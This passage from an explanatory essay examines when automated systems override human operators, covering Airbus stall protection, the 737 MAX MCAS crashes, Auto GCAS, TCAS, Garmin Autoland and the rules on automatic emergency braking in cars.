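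The safety margin was smaller than that outcome suggests. A pilot who pulls fully back commands alpha max, which falls as Mach number rises. If it falls below the frozen reading, even full back stick commands a smaller angle than that reading, and the nose keeps going down. Airbus warned airlines of this in December 2014 and told crews to switch off two of the three air-data units. The European regulator made the procedure mandatory a day later.

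Frozen vanes can also keep the computers from intervening when they should. Six years before Lufthansa 1829, an A320 on a check flight crashed off Perpignan in France, killing all seven people aboard. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that water from a rinsing three days earlier had frozen in two of the aircraft's vanes, which stuck during the cruise. When the crew later slowed down to test the low-speed functions, the real angle of attack rose but the measured one did not, so the stall protection never activated. As in the false intervention on Lufthansa 1829, the computers had rejected the one good vane because the two frozen ones agreed.

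### Habsheim

The argument about the crash at Habsheim, near Mulhouse, has been over whether the computers held back a pilot who needed more from the aircraft. On 26 June 1988 an Air France A320, delivered two days earlier, flew low over an air show with 130 passengers on board. The captain had described a pass at 100 feet. According to the *Final Report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988* (1989), from France's accident investigators, the BEA, the aircraft descended to between 30 and 35 feet with its engines idling and its speed falling. The pilots applied power five or six seconds before the tail struck the trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died in the fire.

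According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary, the commission blamed the low height, the low and falling speed, the idling engines and the late application of power, none of which is a computer fault. Kim (2024) notes in *The Deadly Crash of the First-Ever Commercial A320 Flight* that the captain, Michel Asseline, gave a different account. The A320's automatic full-thrust function couldn't help, because it doesn't operate below 100 feet.

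Critics have concentrated on the last few seconds. One contributor to a pilots' forum argued that the elevators had stopped about 2.5° short of the 17.5° limit on angle of attack. Another contributor, writing as Owain Glyndwr (2014), replied that this was unsurprising and pointed to the investigation of a later accident at Bilbao. That report discusses the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. The software damps this motion, which can keep the nose below the angle a pilot is asking for. The same thing happened on the Hudson, so the critics' observation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the software caused the crash.

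If the missing 2.5° had increased lift by a tenth for three seconds, the aircraft would have risen roughly 15 feet more, minus the height lost to extra drag and the few feet by which the tail drops as the nose comes up. That might have lifted it through thinner branches, or even over some of them. But a pilot with no protection, pulling hard at that speed and height, could easily have stalled. Habsheim is weak evidence against hard limits because the crew had used up nearly all their options before the limit mattered.

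The Bilbao accident is better evidence about computers that overrule pilots. In February 2001, an Iberia A320 flew into strong gusts just before landing there. The gusts triggered the stall protection, which held the nose down while both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks to soften the touchdown. The aircraft hit the runway hard and its nose gear collapsed. Nobody died, and Airbus changed the software.

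### MCAS

The deadliest override in airline history came from Boeing, the manufacturer known for leaving the last word to the pilot. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack their casings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, so the control column gets lighter just where certification rules require it to get heavier. Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the whole horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. It worked like this:

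1. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, a flight computer read a high angle of attack from one vane. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at about 0.27° per second, up to 2.5°, which took a little over nine seconds.
3. The pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches that adjust the trim. Pulling back on the column, which stops runaway trim on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS.
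4. Five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switches, MCAS started again if the vane still showed a high angle.
5. Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the electric trim altogether. The pilots then had to turn the stabiliser back with a hand wheel, which could take enormous force at high speed.

Boeing first planned to let MCAS move the stabiliser 0.6°, then raised this to 2.5° so that the system would also work at low speed. Its safety assessment relied on pilots recognising a malfunction and countering it within about four seconds. In that time the stabiliser moves only 1.1°, which is easy to hold against. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the unexpected nose-down trim alone, although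 a false vane reading would also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left vane that read about 21° too high. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than twenty times with the thumb switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The evening before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and completed their flight. None of these pilots knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

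After that crash Boeing reminded crews of the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019 the left vane reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75° soon after take-off, and MCAS moved the stabiliser before the pilots used the switches. The aircraft was flying very fast with the engines still near take-off thrust, and they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. The flight data suggest that they switched the electric trim back on for help, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

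Boeing treated MCAS as an extension of an existing trim function, meant to make the column feel right, rather than as a limit on the pilot. On paper the pilot kept final authority, since the thumb switches overrode MCAS for as long as somebody pressed them. In practice the pilot had to counter every MCAS input, because uncorrected inputs added up and a few were enough for the more powerful stabiliser to overcome the elevators.

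In the redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020, the software now compares the readings from both vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. MCAS acts once for each high angle-of-attack event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can offset by pulling the column. Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the only safe response is to switch the function off. This makes missed interventions more likely, which is acceptable for a system meant to correct the feel of the column in a rare manoeuvre.

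### The 2025 recall

A different kind of fault appeared on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost height and diverted to Tampa. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that US investigators put the loss at 100 feet and the number of injured at 22. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reports that at least 15 passengers went to hospital.

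Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It told airlines to change the software before the next routine flight. The order affected about half the worldwide A320-family fleet, according to industry sources cited in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025). Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* identifies the computer at fault as the one that turns stick movements into elevator and aileron movements. Thales, which makes the computer, said that it met Airbus's specification and that Thales wasn't responsible for the software. About two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only to go back to an earlier software version, which took around two hours, while hundreds might need new hardware.

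The injuries and the loss of height are the investigators' findings, but the radiation explanation comes from Airbus's own analysis. It is plausible. After Qantas 72, the ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip in the faulty unit. It had too little evidence to decide, but described such strikes as a continuing risk to airborne equipment.

The JetBlue upset is weaker evidence about hard limits than the earlier cases. According to Airbus, the cause was corrupted data inside a flight-control computer, not a protection acting on a wrong reading of the situation. The 777, which has soft limits, also passes its pilot's commands through computers in normal flight, so soft limits alone would not have prevented this kind of fault.

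### The accidents that didn't happen

On 20 July 2012 the crew of an Air France A321 did not notice their speed falling on the approach to Paris. The stall protection activated and the aircraft came to no harm, according to the BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). A year later the crew of an Asiana Boeing 777, a type with soft limits, let their speed fall more than 30 knots below target on the approach to San Francisco. The stick shaker activated about four seconds before the aircraft hit the sea wall, and three passengers died.

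These two flights differed in height, speed and timing, so they are not a controlled experiment. An Airbus as low and slow as the Asiana flight was at the end would have been in trouble too, as Habsheim shows. Still, hard limits exist for events like the Paris flight, and there must be others that no investigator examined.

Airbus has tried to measure the overall effect of envelope protection, which individual accident reports can't show. It gives a figure of 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners, which it defines by fly-by-wire and envelope protection. But newer aircraft also have better displays and more reliable engines, and airlines that can afford them may well spend more on training. As a hypothetical example, if better equipment had halved the accident rate and better-run airlines had halved it again, there would be 25 accidents for every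 100 before. Envelope protection would then explain only the fall from 25 to 11, a reduction of 56 per cent rather than 89.

Even that reduction would be the combined effect of hard and soft limits. By Airbus's definition, the 737 MAX belongs with the older aircraft because it has conventional controls and no envelope protection. A computer that kept overriding the pilots caused both of its crashes, yet they count against the older aircraft and make the latest generation look better by comparison.

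Fatal losses of control are too rare in both the A330 and the 777 for a comparison to give a reliable answer, even between aircraft of the same age at similar airlines. It would also be hard to decide how to count Air France 447, which killed 228 people in an A330. The aircraft's hard limits had already switched off when the crew stalled it. Supporters of hard limits are right that the accident happened because the limits were missing, but critics are also right that pilots shouldn't learn to rely on a protection that disappears when the sensors fail.

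### Sensors, warnings and switches

Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and the MAX crashes all began with faulty angle-of-attack data. MCAS relied on one vane, which is indefensible for a system that could fly an aircraft into the ground, but even the three sensors on each Airbus weren't enough. If a vane froze on one flight in 100,000, and vanes froze independently, two of the three would freeze on the same flight about three times in ten billion. But vanes on the same aircraft are exposed to the same rain and cold air. If just one freeze in a hundred came from a cause that affected two vanes at once, double freezes would happen about once in ten million flights, more than 300 times as often. Adding a fourth vane of the same type would reduce this risk less than comparing the vanes with a source that fails differently, such as an angle calculated from speed, weight and load factor.

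The Lufthansa and MAX failures also had a symptom that software could look for. The computers pushed the nose down, the measured angle of attack stayed too high, and they pushed again. When the sensors work, the measured angle falls as the nose goes down. A reading that doesn't respond is more likely to come from a broken sensor than from a stall, and a computer that tested for this could stop pushing before a pilot had worked out what was wrong.

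The crews had very little help in working out what the computers were doing. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. On the A330, the computers could reject an air-data unit for the rest of a flight without alerting the crew. Lufthansa's pilots saw odd markings on the speed scale, but no message told them that stall protection was active or which vanes it was using. A plain message such as "stall protection active, vanes disagree" might have saved them most of those 55 minutes.

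Finally, none of the crews had a quick and reliable way to stop the computer from overruling them. But an accident in December 2014, less than two months after the Lufthansa flight, is a reason for caution about giving every airliner a single switch that turns the protections off, like the one on the 777. Indonesian investigators found that somebody in the cockpit of AirAsia Flight 8501, an A320, had apparently cut the power to two flight computers to clear a recurring rudder fault. This disconnected the autopilot and turned off the stall protection, which had been working. The aircraft rolled steeply, and less than a minute after losing the protection, the crew stalled it. The crash killed 162 people.

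Pilots also need time to use a switch well. The Lufthansa crew had nearly an hour at 27,000 feet and engineers on the ground reading the sensor values for them. The Ethiopian crew had six minutes from take-off to impact. They chose the right switches but couldn't recover, because by then the stabiliser was too far out of position to move by hand.

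## When does an aircraft take the controls from its pilot?

The crews of the 737 MAX and the Lufthansa A321 were awake and pulling against computers that had misread the situation. US Air Force F-16 pilots, by contrast, were flying undamaged fighters into the ground because they had passed out in a hard turn, had lost track of which way was up, or were concentrating on a target. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

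A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In September 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes the controls and flies the recovery.

### The last safe moment

Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. From the aircraft's position, speed and known performance, the computer predicts the path of a recovery that starts now.
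2. It compares that path with a terrain map stored on board.
3. If the recovery would clear the ground, it does nothing.
4. If the recovery is about to become impossible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is safe, the pilot has control again.

The last safe moment to take control can come thousands of feet above the ground. According to Fighter Sweep, an enthusiasts' site, a student pilot blacked out at about 17,000 feet, and Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet, with the aircraft doing 652 knots. For a dive at angle γ, the pull-out formula used for the China Airlines 747 becomes (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]. If the dive was at 60°, a 5 g recovery from that speed takes about 4,400 feet, and each second of delay adds another 950 feet.

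The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid the ground, even though that is its purpose. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots turn off automation that keeps interfering, and that a needless "fly-up" can itself disorient them. If a sensitive version could prevent 98 of every 100 crashes but half the pilots switched it off, it would prevent only 49. A version that could prevent only 85 would prevent more crashes if every pilot left it on.

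The ranking also means that the system does not intervene when the evidence is uncertain, whereas MCAS pushed the nose down on the reading of one angle-of-attack vane. The ground-collision system's designers openly accepted that it would miss some interventions as a result. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives preventing nuisance warnings priority over recovering the aircraft, and argues that good design can nearly eliminate them. The system avoids them mainly by waiting so long that a pilot who is conscious and looking outside will nearly always have pulled up already.

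In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters. That is a good record, but a system that failed once in 560 attempts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of matching it. The manufacturer's latest count is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved in service, a figure its Israeli chief executive repeated in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. An undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives a similar count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The US Navy is now also adopting the system for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

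These saves are much easier to count than those of Airbus's stall protection, because when an aircraft is pointing at the ground with an unconscious pilot and a few seconds left, there is little doubt that it would otherwise have crashed. But the rate of false interventions can't be worked out from the number of saves.

Auto GCAS acts unless the pilot overrides it. The pilot can also add to the recovery, as when the student regained consciousness partway through and pulled more g than the computer had commanded. But the system starts its recovery late to avoid nuisance activations, which leaves the pilot very little time to cancel it. A pilot who believed the terrain map was wrong would have to recognise the fly-up, judge it mistaken and cancel it almost at once, and if the map was right, cancelling would be fatal. The pilot therefore has little practical authority during the manoeuvre, despite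 having nearly complete freedom until it begins.

### Choosing the nearest safe command

Engineers call the general form of this idea a safety filter. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a process that monitors a system and changes a proposed action only when that action would lead to a later failure. The filter therefore has to identify which situations are still recoverable, meaning that some sequence of controls would prevent a failure from then on.

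For example, a person might be controlling the vertical acceleration of a drone as it descends towards flat ground. The drone is 50 metres up and falling at 20 metres per second, and its motors can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared. At full power it would need 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 10 metres. If the margin falls below zero, the motors can no longer stop the drone before it hits the ground.

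Suppose the person commands no braking. A "last-resort" filter does nothing for half a second, while the drone falls 10 metres and uses up its margin. The filter then discards the person's command and applies full power.

A smoother filter limits how fast the margin can shrink, say by no more than 10 per cent every tenth of a second. Among the commands that stay within this limit, it picks the one closest to the person's. Here it immediately brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared, rising to about 3.4 half a second later. If the person is already braking at 3 metres per second squared when the margin is 10 metres, the filter changes nothing at that moment. In symbols, it chooses the control u that minimises ‖u − u_h‖², where u_h is the person's command, subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x). V(x) is the margin in the present state x, Q(x, u) is the margin after action u, and γ is 0.9 in this example.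 The filter intervenes early when γ is close to one, and lets the person use up the whole margin in one step when γ is zero.

Auto GCAS is closer to the last-resort version, because it replaces the pilot's command with a standard manoeuvre. A smooth filter might not suit a fighter pilot who has to fly low, because it would start adjusting the controls well before there was any danger, which the second requirement forbids.

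It isn't obvious which version people find more intrusive. Oh and colleagues tested both on 83 people in a racing-car simulator, on a model of the Silverstone circuit. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the smooth filter (29 people), the last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25). None of the drivers knew which they had. On-screen arrows showed how far the computer was changing the driver's steering, throttle or brakes.

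| | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |
| Reported sense of control, compared with unassisted drivers | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | Fell from the first session to the second |

The smooth filter intervened one and a half times as often as the last-resort filter, yet its drivers felt significantly more in control. They also had almost no failures and went off the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and neither significantly reduced collisions with the other car.

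Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control, which slightly overstates their evidence. The unassisted drivers reported the most control on average, and the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest loss. The filter also learned its margins by trial and error over more than three weeks in the simulator, so unlike the drone calculation, it does not prove that a situation is recoverable. The drivers were volunteers in a game and could crash without getting hurt.

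In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) had people operate a robot remotely in virtual reality. Participants reported more trust, a greater sense of safety and less interference when the robot shared control and had a safety filter than when they used plain remote control. Some of that benefit may have come from the shared control rather than the filter. They also explain why a designer can't simply average the commands of person and machine. If the person steers left around a post and the machine steers right, either command would avoid the post, but their average would hit it. They therefore apply the filter after combining the two commands.

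### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 freighter and a Russian Tupolev 154 were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who didn't know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015). Either instruction would probably have separated them if everyone had followed it.

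TCAS computers on two aircraft exchange signals and choose opposite directions. They first alert the crews to the traffic and then, if the danger grows, issue a "resolution advisory" such as climb or descend, typically at 1,500 feet per minute. If both crews comply at that rate, the vertical gap grows by 1,000 feet in 20 seconds. If one crew flies level instead, it grows by 500 feet in the same time. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the gap doesn't grow.

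On most aircraft TCAS has no control over the flight path, so in the terms used earlier it is a machine that advises, but the rules give its advice unusual force. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells pilots to disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory promptly, even against a controller's instruction. Under that guidance, pilots facing the conflicting instructions given at Überlingen should follow TCAS, though they still have to move the controls themselves.

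Pilots often don't follow advisories correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air-traffic agency Eurocontrol, used radar recordings to see what aircraft did after an advisory. The sample covered 1,184 events over 12 months, according to a Brazilian government summary. FlightGlobal reported that eight seconds after the first advisory, crews were complying correctly in only 38 per cent of cases. They weren't following it in nearly 24 per cent, and were manoeuvring in the opposite direction in 33 per cent. Compliance with some kinds of advisory improved after 12 seconds, but compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent.

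If two crews each had an independent 38 per cent chance of complying, both would comply in only about one encounter in seven. An earlier Eurocontrol study, described in Fortune, found better compliance. In a sample of more than 800 flights, about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36 per cent for follow-up alarms. None of those incidents ended in an accident.

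Radar data can't show why a crew acted as it did. Some pilots could see the other aircraft and may have had good reason to ignore the advice, and Eurocontrol conceded that its study was "not well placed" to show directly whether safety had suffered. Flying opposite to the advice is harder to excuse, because the other aircraft's computer has calculated its own escape manoeuvre on the assumption that the two will separate. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of controllers and pilots called the trend alarming and asked for better recurrent training.

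Airbus has gone further with its A380 and A350, which can fly the advisory automatically. It added this function partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks From In Flight Pilot Error Persist*. Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends the function, and another that reduces the number of alerts, to address pilots' poor compliance with advisories.

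There is a good case for automating this response, because the pilot has only seconds to act and the system has information the pilot lacks about which way the other aircraft's computer is telling its crew to go. But the autopilot can fly an advisory only if TCAS issues one, and Michalski and Drozdowski found aircraft flying every day in busy European airspace with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic alerts only.

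### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland takes control for much longer than any of these systems. It is for small aircraft, many of which fly with one pilot. If that pilot collapses, a passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there and lands.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an in-service emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes Garmin's confirmation. At first the event looked like the rescue of an incapacitated pilot. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that the system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

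Both people on board were pilots, and both were conscious. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland had activated automatically. Heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged. The landing confirms that the system works in a real emergency, but the crew might well have landed the aircraft themselves, so it doesn't confirm that Autoland saved anybody.

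It would be harsh to call this a false intervention, because software can't directly observe whether a pilot is fit to fly and has to rely on signs such as low cabin pressure. Asking the pilot isn't reliable either, since people short of oxygen often feel well. Taking control first and letting a capable crew take it back is sensible when there is time, as there was here. The King Air's pilots could monitor the whole descent and disengage the system if they saw it going wrong, whereas an F-16 pilot in a fly-up has a second or two to react.

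## Who prevails when a car brakes and its driver disagrees?

Many countries' rules let a driver cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB) with the steering wheel or the accelerator. The driver has about as little time to object as an F-16 pilot in a fly-up, but both controls are already within reach.

An AEB system monitors the road with a camera, a radar or both. When it detects a car or pedestrian in the way, it divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nothing changes. A car doing 50 km/h towards a stopped car 30 metres ahead has about 2.2 seconds. As that time runs down, the system warns the driver, adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and applies the brakes itself if the driver doesn't brake at all. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024),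 a rule from the US road-safety regulator, treats all of these functions as parts of AEB. Only braking without the driver is plainly an initiating override, since a driver who is already braking has asked for at least some of the added force.

### The last moment to brake

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Without braking, it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so braking alone can avoid a stationary obstacle only if it starts at least that long before the car would otherwise hit it. On a dry road a car can brake at about 9 m/s², so braking must start at least 0.77 seconds before that moment at 50 km/h and 1.54 seconds before it at 100 km/h.

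Surprised drivers usually need 1 to 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and press the brake. Suppose a car stops across the lane 1.5 seconds ahead of a driver doing 50 km/h. If the driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, the cars collide at 39 km/h. An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that needs half a second to recognise the obstacle and reach full braking stops the car about three metres short of it.

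The case for letting the machine start braking is strong, but it doesn't settle how early braking should start, because the driver might be about to steer round the obstacle. Moving a distance d sideways at a lateral acceleration b takes √(2d/b) seconds, whatever the car's speed. A driver who needs to move 2 metres and can manage 5 m/s² therefore needs 0.89 seconds, plus the time the car takes to start turning.

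| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.89 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.89 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 0.89 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.89 s |

Below about 58 km/h, an automatic braking system can still stop the car in time if it waits to brake until the driver can no longer swerve clear. Above that speed, waiting that long leaves too little room to stop. At 80 km/h, the car would hit the obstacle at 42 km/h. To avoid contact, the system would have to brake a third of a second earlier, and it would then sometimes brake when the driver was just about to swerve.

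### How a driver cancels the braking

Many countries outside North America follow *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which sets requirements for cars that have AEB but leaves each country to decide whether to make AEB compulsory. The European Union has made it compulsory for new cars. The regulation's original text requires the system to work at least between 10 and 60 km/h and to command braking of at least 5 m/s². It also requires a passenger car on a dry road to avoid hitting a stationary car from speeds up to 40 km/h. From 60 km/h, the passenger car may still hit the stationary one at 35 km/h, with about a third of its original kinetic energy.

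These figures imply fairly late braking. If the brakes reached 9 m/s² instantly, a car could meet the limits for speeds between 45 and 60 km/h by starting to brake about 0.6 seconds before impact. Real brakes take time to build up force, so systems have to start a little sooner. Even so, the minimum standard lets a manufacturer delay braking until the driver has little or no chance of swerving.

The regulation also lets the driver interrupt the system at any time during the warning or the braking, through a deliberate action that shows awareness of the emergency. Its examples are steering, using the indicator, and "kick-down", which means pressing the accelerator hard to the floor. Each manufacturer chooses which actions its cars will recognise and gives the testing service a list.

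In practice, this veto depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. A driver pulling out to overtake has probably signalled and is already turning the wheel, so the action that cancels the braking is one they were going to take anyway. A driver caught by surprise first has to work out that the car is braking for nothing. If that takes 1.2 seconds, full braking will already have slowed the car from 100 to 61 km/h, or from 50 to 11. The warning doesn't give the driver much more time. When the obstacle is a car, the regulation requires a warning 0.8 seconds before braking only if the closing speed is too high for the system to prevent the collision and the system can predict the emergency that early. For a pedestrian, the warning may come at the same moment as the braking.

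But even a late veto can help the car behind. If that car is following at 100 km/h with a one-second gap, it is about 28 metres back. Its driver also takes 1.2 seconds to react, so if the first car brakes to a stop and the second brakes equally hard, the second needs a gap of 33 metres to avoid a collision, and it hits the first car. If the first driver cancels the braking after 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks by only 13 metres.

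Drivers also sometimes kick down by mistake, because they think the accelerator is the brake and press harder when the car doesn't slow. The software may be unable to tell this apart from a deliberate attempt to accelerate out of danger. If it responds to the pedal, it may cancel the braking for a driver who was trying to stop, but if it ignores the pedal, the driver can't override the braking. Other signals, such as steering, might help distinguish the two cases, but the software has well under a second to use them.

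The UN rules also let manufacturers fit an off switch, but using it must take at least two deliberate actions, it must not work above 10 km/h, and AEB must switch back on whenever the driver restarts the car. According to the regulation's introduction, false braking should not be so common that drivers want to switch the system off, which was also a concern in the design of Auto GCAS.

### The Vienna Convention

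The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Under an amendment in force since 2016, a system that brakes by itself complies with that rule if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

The Convention does not itself guarantee the driver a veto. It would accept an AEB system with no override if a UN regulation approved one, but Regulation 152 requires an override. A system can also comply with the Convention by having either an override or an off switch. The off switch gives the driver less control, because a driver can use it before setting out but will not find it in 0.77 seconds. The United States is not a party to the Convention.

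### The American standard

The US standard, FMVSS 127, sets much stricter requirements for braking performance. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and published a slightly revised version that November.

| | UN Regulation 152 (original text) | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work for cars ahead | 10–60 km/h | 10–145 km/h |
| Speeds for pedestrians | 20–60 km/h | 10–73 km/h |
| Required result | No impact at lower speeds, reduced impact at higher ones | No contact in track tests at up to 100 km/h |
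| False braking | Avoid braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision | Two false-activation tests |
| Off switch | Allowed, with restrictions | No manual control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off |

In the American false-activation tests, a car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and between two parked cars. These are sensible tests for a radar, but a system could pass both and still brake for a shadow. The UN criterion is broader and harder to measure. It also depends on what a driver would see, so correctly braking for a danger the driver has missed could count against a system.

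None of the four main requirements that NHTSA lists for the US standard gives the driver a way to interrupt the braking. The standard allows cars to deactivate AEB automatically in certain situations, but NHTSA refused carmakers' request to fit a manual control for deactivating it as well.

Carmakers objected most strongly to the no-contact requirement. NHTSA's 2023 proposal applied it at up to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and up to 100 km/h if the driver does. At 80 km/h, a car has to start full braking at least 1.23 seconds before impact, when a driver could still swerve. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed to NHTSA research at 16 to 40 km/h in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If it varied as much at 80 km/h, a car that started braking 0.15 seconds too late would hit the obstacle at 28 km/h. Manufacturers can guard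 against this only by making cars brake sooner, which makes them brake more often for dangers that would have passed anyway.

The Alliance asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to accept cars that passed some but not all of their test runs, such as five out of seven. A car that avoids contact 95 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of passing seven runs in a row, but a 99.6 per cent chance of passing at least five. NHTSA rejected both requests. It argued that one car in its 2023 tests had met the requirements and cost less than the market average. The Alliance replied that even this car had not avoided contact on every run of the hardest test. NHTSA also cited 70 km/h tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In those tests, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10 per cent of 2023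 models to 56 per cent of 2024 models.

Later results favoured the carmakers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, reports that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. This supports the Alliance's argument that the standard required too much too soon. It lends less support to the Alliance's other claim, that cars built to the standard would brake erratically. NHTSA is now asking the public for data on false and unexpected braking.

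### A standard in limbo

The Alliance challenged the standard at the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) contests the May 2024 rule as amended in November. On 20 January the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) temporarily delayed the effective date of the November amendments.

According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Department of Transportation asked the court on 24 February 2025 to pause the case while the department reviewed the rule. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed four days later. In a status report of 23 March 2026, the department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to amend the rule and give manufacturers two more years.

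NHTSA announced that proposal on 24 November 2026. It has not yet extended the deadlines, despite the press release's headline. If it adopts the change, large manufacturers will have until 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small ones until 2032 instead of 2030. The lawsuit was still pending when the proposal was announced, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a machine-translated Reuters report. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

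American cars will keep braking automatically whatever the court decides. By late 2023, the 20 manufacturers that had volunteered to fit automatic emergency braking had it in at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. The dispute is about how well the system must work, and therefore how early it must brake.

### Crashes avoided

The evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents crashes is much better than the evidence on aircraft envelope protection, because rear-end crashes are so common. In 2019 American police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, in which 1,798 people died.

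NHTSA's rule cites IIHS estimates that automatic emergency braking halves front-to-rear crashes and that the pedestrian version reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. IIHS researchers compared police-reported crashes involving cars with and without the system, and also found that a warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 27 per cent. If that figure is comparable with the halving estimate, automatic braking prevents nearly twice as many of these crashes as a warning alone.

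A larger 2025 study by a partnership of carmakers, NHTSA and the research organisation MITRE used data on 98 million vehicles. AEB was associated with 46 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes in models from 2015 to 2017, and 52 per cent fewer in models from 2021 to 2023. The pedestrian version was associated with only 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

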